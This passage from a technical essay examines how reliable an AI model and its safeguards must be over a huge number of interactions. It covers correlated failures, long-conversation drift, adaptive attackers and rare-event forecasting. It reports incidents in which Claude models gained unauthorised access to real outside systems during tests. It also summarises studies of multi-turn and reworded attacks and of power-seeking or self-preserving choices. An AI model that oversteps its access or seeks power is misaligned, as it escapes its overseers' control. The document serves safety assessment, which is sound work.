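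**Blocks.** Suppose an assistant stores its replies to common questions and serves each one to 1,000 users, so that an unsafe reply makes all 1,000 interactions unsafe. A billion interactions then amount to a million independent blocks, and the limit becomes 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000 ≤ 5%. This allows p to be as high as 5.1 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 19.5 million, which is a thousand times higher than if every interaction were independent. If an unsafe block contained only ten unsafe interactions, because the other 990 users got some extra protection, p could be only ten times higher. The increase depends on how many interactions fail together, and the size of the block only caps that number.

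All of a new model's interactions share a failure rate that nobody knows exactly. Even if the interactions are independent once the rate is known, they are dependent for someone who doesn't know it, because each unsafe event is evidence that the rate is high.

A common way to describe such uncertainty is a gamma distribution, which covers all positive rates and has a mean m and a shape a. The standard deviation is the mean divided by √a, so a small a represents great uncertainty. If the rate is r, the chance of no unsafe event is e^(−Nr). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives (1 + Nm/a)^(−a), which has to be at least 1 − δ. Solving for the mean rate gives

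m ≤ (a/N)((1 − δ)^(−1/a) − 1)

At a = 1, the permitted mean is 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹, hardly more than under independence. At a = 0.01 it is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, about 33 times more, and at a = 0.005 it is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Nobody can observe a, yet halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 loosens the requirement by a factor of 85.

An assessor who chooses this shape because it seems suitably uncertain also assumes that the model will probably never fail. With a at 0.01 and the mean at its limit, there is an even chance that the failure rate is below 10⁻³⁷, which is effectively zero.

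Suppose there is a 3% chance that the AI model has a hidden defect that causes an unsafe event once in a million interactions, and that it never fails otherwise. If the defect exists, a billion interactions will trigger it about a thousand times, so at least one unsafe event is practically certain. If it doesn't, there will be none, so the total risk is 3%, which is within the budget.

The average failure rate is 3% of one in a million, or 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is nearly 600 times the limit for independent interactions. A developer who assumed independence at that rate would expect 30 unsafe events and calculate about a one in ten trillion chance of having none. Miller's program, which was perfect with probability 0.99, has the same structure.

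More use adds little to the risk from such a defect. The risk is 1.9% after a million interactions and only 3% after a trillion. Unlike a model whose failure rate is known to be above zero, this model has a 97% chance of never failing.

| Dependence model | Average failure rate | Average unsafe events per deployment | Chance of any | Average number when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.051 | 5% | 1.03 |
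| Blocks of 1,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 51 | 5% | 1,026 |
| Shared rate, a = 0.1 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.067 | 5% | 1.3 |
| Shared rate, a = 0.01 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 | 5% | 34 |
| Shared rate, a = 0.005 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 143 | 5% | 2,850 |
| Hidden defect, 3% chance | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 30 | 3% | 1,000 |

### What a looser limit costs

Dependence doesn't change the average number of unsafe events at a given failure rate, so a developer who uses a looser limit accepts more unsafe events on average. If interactions fail together in blocks of 1,000 and the failure rate is at its limit, about one deployment in twenty has unsafe events, and it has about a thousand of them. If interactions are independent and the rate is at the limit for that case, about one deployment in twenty is still affected, but it usually has only one unsafe event.

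Whether that matters depends on the harm. If the unsafe event is publishing instructions for a chemical weapon, the first copy may cause most of the damage. If it is deleting a customer's files, a thousand deletions are roughly a thousand times as bad as one, and support staff must deal with them all at about the same time. For harms like this, a developer should also limit the average number of unsafe events, because the claim that every interaction is safe is equally false after one deletion or a thousand.

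The looser limit also holds only if the dependence model is correct. Suppose the assistant's engineers change the cache so that each stored reply reaches 10 users instead of 1,000. The language model and the failure rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ are unchanged, but the billion interactions now form 100 million blocks, and the chance of an unsafe event rises from 5% to 99.4%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) warns of a similar problem with calculations that wrongly assume independence, where the result looks reassuring and nothing in the system shows that the assumption is false. The paper also limits any such certificate to the model versions that the developer measured.

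At these rates, a developer would need a great deal of data to measure the dependence instead of assuming it. Li proves that it takes on the order of 1/p trials to show that two steps ever fail together, where p is the probability that they do. For two interactions in the same block, p is 5.1 × 10⁻⁸, so a developer would need about 58 million pairs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure. Even then, one joint failure wouldn't establish that the whole block fails.

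Measured dependence can also be an artefact. Li at first found a correlation of almost 1 between the two stages of the security agent, because the second stage's labels were the first stage's labels renamed. When the second stage had a different task, the correlation averaged 0.30. Most of that correlation seems to come from inputs that are hard at both stages, since it was about as strong when different models handled the two stages.

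*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* recommends recording the order of requests, the boundaries between conversations and identifiers for shared services to help assess dependence. It also cautions that no single statistical method suits every kind of dependence. (Dependence also reduces how much we can learn from a set of tests, but that is a separate problem.) The best justification for a looser limit, however, is a known mechanism, such as a cache that provably serves identical replies. Without one, the developer should use δ/N.

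### Long conversations

The safe limit of δ/N applies to the average failure rate in actual use, including the hundredth reply to a persistent user. Testers who send only opening messages don't measure that rate. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) notes that accumulated context and earlier errors can make later failures more likely, causing failures to cluster within an interaction.

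In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one medical and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a persistent user. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, but this fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply and between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first.

The decline continued even when the simulated user's messages became milder, which suggests that the models were responding to the whole history and not just the latest message. Salmani and Lewis caution that a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful goal. They also used one automated judge and only two requests, so the percentages may not apply to other subjects.

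This kind of drift raises the average failure rate, unlike dependence that only clusters a fixed number of failures. In the running example of 200 million five-reply conversations, a 5% budget means each conversation may fail with probability at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the rate is the same at every reply, each reply may fail with probability at most 5 × 10⁻¹¹. But if the rate doubles with each reply, the five rates add up to 31 times the first, so the first must be 8 × 10⁻¹² or less. A developer who tested only first replies and ignored the doubling would set the limit about six times too high.

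An agent can drift in the same way through smaller lapses. *SafetyDrift* (2026) followed agents built on Claude Sonnet through 182 runs and found that an agent in a mildly unsafe state moved to an outright violation at the next step about 12% of the time. At that rate, an agent that otherwise stayed in the mild state would have a 47% chance of a violation within five steps. A failure rate averaged over all steps would hide this, because it mixes steps taken from the mild state with steps taken from a safe one.

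*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests counting whole conversations. This avoids the need to model the drift, if the test conversations are as long and as persistent as the real ones.

### Attackers who learn from near misses

The probability that every interaction is safe depends on how much attackers learn from failed attempts, since each refusal may show them which wording came close to working. An attacker who finds a way to make the model misbehave can also share it, and thousands of others may then use it, but this hardly affects the probability because the first success has already made the universal safety claim false.

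Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, and the first has a success probability of 10⁻¹¹. If that probability never changes, the attacker's total chance of success is about one in 100 million, and five million such attackers would use up a 5% budget. If each failed attempt raises the next one's probability by a relative 1%, the total is about 2,100 times larger, and around 2,400 attackers would use up the budget.

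The chain rule still applies, but the conditional rates now rise as the clean record gets longer, so we can no longer count on positive dependence to make a long clean record more likely. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who reads each reply before writing the next message. It shows that the chance of staying safe for k turns is at least s^k, where s is the lowest probability of a safe turn from any safe point in the conversation. The bound uses the lowest probability rather than the average because the attacker can steer towards the points where the model is weakest. The guarantee weakens quickly as the conversation gets longer. If s is 95%, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is 60% for ten turns and 8% for fifty.

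*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) imposes a similar condition on dangerous tasks that take an agent several steps. Its limit on each attempt's chance of success must hold whatever happened before that attempt. The paper illustrates why with a two-step task in which a hidden factor makes either every attempt succeed or every attempt fail. If a fresh attempt at either step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that both steps succeed would be one in a million if they were independent, but it is actually one in a thousand.

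Partial success helps an attacker most when the attacker can keep the progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare tasks in which a failure sends the agent back to the start with tasks in which the agent keeps every completed step. For a task with four steps, a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt and 100 attempts, their formulas give a chance of completing the task of about one in ten billion if failures erase progress and about four in a million if progress is kept. A developer who tests single attacks in fresh conversations would see the same success rate per attempt in both cases.

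### One misconfiguration, four incidents

Real failures have already shared a cause. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved.

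The four incidents involved seven test runs, because four runs of one test attacked the same target. We could therefore count seven failures by run, four by incident or one by cause. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Counting seven unsafe runs gives a rate of about one in 69 million. If runs were independent and that rate persisted, the chance of another 481 million runs without an incident would be less than one in a thousand.

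But a forecast like that would overstate the risk if the partner has closed the connection and nothing similar is wrong elsewhere, and it would greatly understate the risk for a new batch of tests with the same fault. The hidden-defect model fits better, because the risk depends mainly on whether another such fault exists. Counts of past incidents may also be too low, because the first review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident.

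The open connection and the models' behavior both contributed to the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The September assessment revised this, finding that the models had misread evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still concluded that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

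In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures carry over to real situations, but going from 80% to 30% would do little to support a claim that every interaction is safe. If ten runs met the same situation and were otherwise independent, the newer models would still have a 97% chance of at least one harmful action. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to bring the rate per run in that situation down to about 0.5%.

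A common cause can also link failures at different companies. IBM reports that a testing misconfiguration also gave a Meta model unintended internet access, during an evaluation by Irregular, the firm that Anthropic had named in July as its partner. If a regulator allows each of twenty developers a 5% chance of an unsafe event, the chance that at least one has such an event is 64%, as calculated earlier, but only if the developers' failures are independent. With shared suppliers and faults, the chance could be as low as 5%, and with mutually exclusive failures it could be 100%. Allowing each developer 0.25% keeps the chance of at least one unsafe event across the industry within 5% in every case.

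## Allow for interactions that differ in risk

A request for a nerve-agent recipe is riskier than a request for a pancake recipe, but the calculations so far gave both the same failure rate. Jones and colleagues describe each query by its elicitation probability, the probability that a single response to it produces the unsafe event. Because replies are partly random, this probability is often small but not zero. If a model refuses a query 99 times in 100 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.01, and a tester who sends the query once will probably record a pass.

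Treat each interaction as one query and its reply, and write p_i for the elicitation probability of the i-th query. If the replies are independent once we know the queries, the chance of at least one unsafe event is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

or 1 − Π(1 − p_i) for short. When the probabilities are small, the result depends almost entirely on their sum. By the bounds given earlier for use that never ends, a sum of 0.05 means a chance between 4.9% and 5%, whether a billion queries contribute equally or one query contributes everything.

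Nobody knows in advance which queries will arrive. If each comes independently from the same population, the failure rate p is the average elicitation probability in that population, and (1 − p)^N is exactly the chance of no unsafe event. So the limit of one in 19.5 billion still applies to the average. But the average can be very hard to measure, and it can change if the queries change, even when the model stays the same.

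### One dangerous query in ten million

Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.01 for one query in 10⁷ and zero for all the others. The average probability is then 10⁻⁹. A billion queries will include about 100 dangerous ones, which produce one unsafe event on average, so the chance of at least one is 63%. But a test of 10,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including a dangerous query, so 99.9% of such tests would find nothing, however often the testers repeated each query.

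For a fixed number of replies, testers are more likely to get an unsafe one by sending new queries than by repeating old ones. In this example, ten million different queries, each answered once, have about a 1% chance of producing an unsafe reply, compared with 0.1% for ten thousand queries answered a thousand times each. This holds generally when new queries come from the same population and take no extra effort or money to obtain, because every repeat of a harmless query is wasted.

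A query can be dangerous without looking unusual. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to trick the model under test. One question asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The researchers estimated that Phi-4, an open-weight model, would answer the original wording harmfully about five times in a trillion attempts and one of the rewordings about once in 670. A tester who tried only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from that rewording by a factor of about 300 million.

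Failures also tend to cluster in certain kinds of input. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) therefore uses importance sampling, which draws more test queries from the kinds of input where the model fails most and then corrects for the uneven sample.

### How a few people can change the average

In the example, 900 extra dangerous queries among a billion would raise the average elicitation probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ and the chance of an unsafe event from 63% to over 99.99%. One determined person could send that many. If every query had the same elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹, another 900 would make no noticeable difference.

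Retries have the same effect. Suppose the 100 people who send a dangerous query each try again after a refusal, for up to ten attempts in all. The billion interactions now include up to 1,000 dangerous queries, and the chance that at least one succeeds is again over 99.99%. A test set in which each distinct query appears once would not reflect this, because people are more likely to repeat a refused request than an answered one.

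For common kinds of misbehaviour, the mix of queries may matter less. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. When they used GPT-5.4 throughout and changed only the period the conversations came from, the rates of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked changed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. An increase of that size would still turn a 5% risk into 12%. Any rate they could measure with their 1.3 million conversations is far above one in a billion, so it depends on many users rather than a handful.

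Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. They warn that old conversations may not trigger failures that come with a model's new features, and that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. (The chance is about 10%.)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generated prompts by using a separate language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into text. They then estimated how often twelve models would respond to such prompts with extremely long or repetitive output. The estimates varied substantially when they changed the model used to generate the prompts. They therefore treat such a probability as a property of both the tested model and the prompt population, and caution against reading it as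 a rate in deployment. A developer who states a failure rate should likewise say which queries it averages over.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A test without a single failure can still reveal that some queries came closer to failing than others. Jones and colleagues measure elicitation probabilities on a small test set and extrapolate from the highest ones to a larger deployment of n queries. They forecast three quantities:

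- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one unsafe event when the model answers each query once, which is the formula 1 − Π(1 − p_i).

Of the three measures, a universal safety claim has to limit the aggregate risk. The table compares two models that have the same aggregate risk over a billion queries but very different values for the other two measures.

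| | Every query at 10⁻⁹ | One in 10⁷ at 0.01, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Average elicitation probability | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Worst-query risk | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 0.001 | 0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), with natural logarithms. A probability of one in a billion scores −3.0, 0.01 scores −1.5, and 0.5 scores 0.4. The method uses this scale because of a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random quantities tends towards one of three shapes. If it is the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues offer only an analogy with other scaling laws to explain why language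 models should follow the Gumbel shape, so the evidence for it comes mostly from their experiments.

Let R(x) be the share of queries that score above x. The method fits the line

log R(x) = ax + b

to the ten highest scores in the test, where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition R(Q(n)) is 1/n, whose logarithm is −log n. So −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

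Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The published paper has log n − b in the brackets, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with log n + b.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line passes through a score of −2.5 at one query in 100 and −2.2 at one in 1,000. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The line then has a = −7.68 and b = −23.8, and the score rises by 0.3 with every tenfold increase in n. At one in 100,000 the score is −1.6, so the forecast elicitation probability for the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 queries is 0.7%. The misprinted sign would give 99%. At one in a billion the correct formula gives 22%, so the worst query alone would exceed a 5% risk budget for a billion interactions with this model.

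### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological questions. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test set, which amounts to assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution.

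The forecasts' error is measured in powers of ten, so an average error of 1 means they were typically wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line: average error | As a factor | Log-normal: average error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 | 47 | 2.37 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 6 | 3.66 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.29 | 19 | 2.52 | 333 |

The straight line was clearly better, and it also erred more often on the safe side, underestimating the worst-query risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time. The aggregate-risk forecasts used 1,000 test queries and covered deployments of up to 500,000 queries, which the experimenters built by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000.

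A developer who wants early warning of a problem can tolerate these errors, but one who wants to promise a 5% risk can't. If the expected number of unsafe events were 19 times the forecast, a forecast risk of 5% would really be about 62%. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but in their experiments they extrapolated by a factor of at most 900 when forecasting the worst query. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require a factor of a million.

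In most of these experiments, the "unsafe event" was one fixed harmful sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. Angell and colleagues criticise this as a hand-made stand-in for actual harm, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key ingredient or step. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. But you can't measure an elicitation probability much below one in 500 with 500 replies, so this check covered only fairly large probabilities.

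They also tested whether some of 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.06, half that of the log-normal method. The forecasts were less accurate at predicting which of two models would write more effective attack queries at the same cost. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice.

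All of this assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small beta test. They acknowledge that people may use a more capable model in new ways, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Where the straight line breaks

Drawing test queries from the same distribution as deployment queries isn't enough. In the example with one dangerous query in ten million, a test of 10,000 queries drawn from the right population would almost certainly contain only harmless ones. A line through their scores carries no information about the dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that when a test misses a kind of query, the forecast is too low. They also prove that two populations of queries can be as similar as you like by two standard measures, yet their worst queries can differ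 by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

They then tried the method on 85,601 real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the highest actual probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

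Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and the result concerns a single word. In another of their experiments, with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the forecasts for four of five other scores were too high on average, partly because the method tends to overestimate even when the tail is perfectly straight. If the deployment is 100 times larger than the test, the average forecast is what one would expect if it were 460 times larger. This probably helps to explain why Jones and colleagues saw underestimates only a third of the time. But this bias is not a reliable safety margin, because leaving a kind of query out of the test can cause an underestimate of any size.

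Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where users try to extract a password, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In their first attempts on the toxic prompts, the trained models replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept replies normal and reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

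*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes more precise estimates of the individual elicitation probabilities used in the forecast. These estimates could replace the fixed sentences. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful reply to each of 7,725 reworded questions, and used 30% of them to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the second group was only 2.3 times the size of the first, and nearly every original question had rewordings in both. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how accurate such predictions would be for a large deployment with unfamiliar queries.

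### Asking the same question a hundred times

Repeating a query does help for estimating that query's elicitation probability. A query that fails 1% of the time has a 3% chance of failing at least once in three attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, four models answered each of 90 prompts 100 times at temperature zero, the setting that makes replies least random. The prompts covered 18 categories of risk. Every model failed on some prompts that had produced no failures in three attempts.

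The study also reports that Gemma and GPT-OSS scored nearly the same after three attempts, 0.978 and 0.989, but failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time over a hundred attempts, by its broadest definition of failure. It attributes the difference to the number of attempts, which can't be the whole explanation. More attempts at the same prompts make an average more precise but don't change its expected value. Under the study's scoring rules, the labels from the hundred attempts imply a score of about 0.88 for Gemma, too far below 0.978 to be chance. Something else must have differed between the two rounds, perhaps the grading.

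The failure rate of GPT-OSS also fell from about 8% to 3% when the testers raised the temperature from 0 to 0.8, so an elicitation probability depends on the model's settings as well as the query. A developer who tests at one temperature and deploys at another has not measured the probability that applies in deployment.

Repeating the same prompts can't reveal anything about queries outside the set. If one query in ten million is dangerous, 90 prompts drawn from ordinary use have about a one in 110,000 chance of including a dangerous one. According to the study, its failure probabilities apply to the tested conditions and are not "universal safety guarantees".

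### Attackers who choose their queries

The average elicitation probability weights each query by how often people send it. A query that no ordinary user would write, such as a question followed by an optimised string of gibberish, adds nothing to the average even if it elicits the behaviour every time. But an attacker can send it, so a model with an average of zero over a year of ordinary traffic may still fail on the first day that someone attacks it.

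The two models in the earlier table both had an average elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹. If every query has that probability, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a one in three million chance of success. If instead one query in ten million has a probability of 0.01, an attacker who has found such a query and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance. Finding one by random guessing would take ten million queries on average, but attackers start from requests that are likely to be dangerous and keep whatever seems to work.

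Even a crude search can be effective. Sending the original wording of the question about gender to Phi-4 2,500 times would give about a one in 80 million chance of success. Using the same number of attempts to try each of the 25 rewordings 100 times would give a 14% chance from the most harmful rewording alone.

A developer therefore needs to limit the *highest* elicitation probability of any query an attacker could send. If attackers make a million attempts in a year and the developer allots the whole 5% budget to them, a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ on every possible query is enough. This is true even if attackers learn from each reply, as long as the limit holds regardless of what happened in earlier interactions. The dangerous query in the example has an elicitation probability 200,000 times this limit. Testing a sample of queries cannot establish such a limit, because the worst query may not be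 in the sample.

Developers should search for the worst query themselves, but an unsuccessful search doesn't yield a probability. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can miss failures by searching in the wrong places, and can find failures too rare to arise in practice. Eshra and colleagues note that automated red-teaming shows where a model fails but not how likely ordinary use is to reach that failure. If a skilled team searches for a month and finds nothing, that is some evidence that attackers with similar skill and time would also fail. It is much weaker evidence about better attackers, or about the same attackers a year later with better tools.

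A developer can still use an average rate if it states that the claim covers only ordinary use. This is reasonable for an agent that might delete files by mistake, because most users want the same outcome as the developer. It is much less useful for a model that might give instructions for making chemical weapons, because the people most likely to misuse them are also the most likely to keep searching for a query that works.

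## Adjust the rate when harm takes several failures

So far, we have assumed that a single failure is enough to cause an unsafe event. Developers usually add safeguards, so instructions for a chemical weapon might reach a user only if the model writes them and a filter on its replies misses them. The 5% budget then applies only to cases where both fail, so the model and the filter can each fail far more often than the system as a whole.

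### Safeguards that fail independently

Suppose an unsafe event requires k safeguards to fail on the same interaction, counting the model's own refusal as one of them. If each fails with probability q, independently of the others, they all fail with probability q^k. This has to stay within the permitted rate of about δ/N, so

q ≤ (δ/N)^(1/k)

| Safeguards that must all fail | Permitted q, a billion interactions | One failure in | Permitted q, a trillion interactions |
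|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 19.5 billion | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 140,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,700 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 370 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

A developer can realistically measure a rate of one failure in 140,000. Extra safeguards also reduce how much more reliable each one must become as use grows. If use increases a thousandfold, a single safeguard needs three more nines of reliability, but two safeguards need only one and a half more each.

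The safeguards don't have to be equally good, because only the product of their failure rates matters. If the model writes the instructions once in a million interactions, the filter can miss up to one in 19,500 of those replies. By the chain rule of probability, this product is exact even if the failures aren't independent, provided the filter's miss rate is measured on the unsafe replies the model actually writes. Developers more often measure it on harmful texts assembled for testing. Using that rate assumes that the model's real failures are no harder to catch, but they may well be harder, because a user who disguises a request well enough to get an answer may get one that is disguised the same way.

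### A cause that defeats both

Suppose two safeguards each fail at the permitted rate of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, but 1% of the first safeguard's failures come from a cause that also defeats the second. The joint failure rate is then about 7 × 10⁻⁸, roughly 1,400 times the permitted joint rate. Over a billion interactions, we would expect about 72 unsafe events instead of 0.05.

To get back within the budget, each safeguard could fail only once in 195 million interactions. The second safeguard therefore lets the first fail 100 times as often as it could alone, compared with 140,000 times as often if their failures were independent. A third safeguard adds almost no protection if the same cause defeats it too. Two safeguards work nearly as well as independent ones only if the fraction of failures with a shared cause is about as small as the failure rate itself. If each fails once in 200,000 interactions,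 at most one failure in 200,000 can have a shared cause.

One mistaken assumption in a design can make several safeguards fail together. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system judged healthier sent the commands. On this flight, that computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed, so the same mistaken assumption about what makes a computer healthy disabled both the pumps and the warning.

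AI safeguards can also easily fail for the same reason. If a developer trains the model and the filter on the same list of dangerous chemicals, both may miss a chemical that isn't on the list. Bensalem and colleagues warn that when several layers of protection rely on the same language model, a single weakness in it can defeat them all. They add that using different models helps only partly, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer still examines the same plan.

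### Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

Software engineers once hoped to make program failures independent by having separate teams write versions to the same specification. A voting system would run all the versions and take the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates this idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce.

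Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

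The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

Based on the published counts, the average version failed about 700 times in the million tests. A randomly chosen pair failed together about 13 times, compared with 0.36 times if failures were independent. Requiring both versions to fail would therefore have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 54, rather than the 1,900 expected under independence. On average, a second version shared about 1.8% of the first version's failures, so the 1% in the example above is not pessimistic.

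Pairs varied widely around this average. Many never failed together, but one version from Virginia failed on 71 tests and one from California failed on all of them, so adding the second to the first would have prevented none of those failures.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and some were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

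Their programs were short and written by students, and the researchers counted errors in intermediate results as failures. Advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concludes only that calculations based on independence overstate the value of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight controls built this way have had enormous use with apparently no critical failure.

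Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provide a model of how teams that never communicate can still fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a team's program will fail on input x, which measures how difficult that input is. The average of θ over all inputs is the ordinary failure rate, q. Two separate teams both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ², which equals

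q² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The joint rate is q² only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that two safeguards can fail only on the same difficult inputs, which make up one in 10,000, and that each fails on 7.2% of them. Each safeguard then has the permitted average failure rate of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. But they fail together at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed for joint failures, even though their failures are independent on each difficult input.

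If the two safeguards work differently, each has its own difficulty function, and the rate at which both fail becomes q₁q₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂). The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both. It is negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then both fail together less often than independent safeguards would. This is a good reason to choose a second safeguard that works differently from the first, even if it is less reliable on its own. A second language model that reads the same conversation will probably fail on many of the same inputs, whereas a rule about which files an agent may touch doesn't depend on the conversation.

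In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that a developer can't test at these rates whether two safeguards are independent. They also find the arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

### Pair the model with a safeguard that may be faultless

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two systems fail independently. Their example comes from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. Its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

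Let p_A be the probability that the first system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the second contains any fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which a faulty second system fails whenever the first does. The reactor is then in danger only if the first system fails and the second is faulty. A difficult demand makes the first system more likely to fail but doesn't affect whether the second contains a fault, because any fault is there before the demand arrives. So if p_A and p_B are known, the joint failure rate is at most p_A × p_B.

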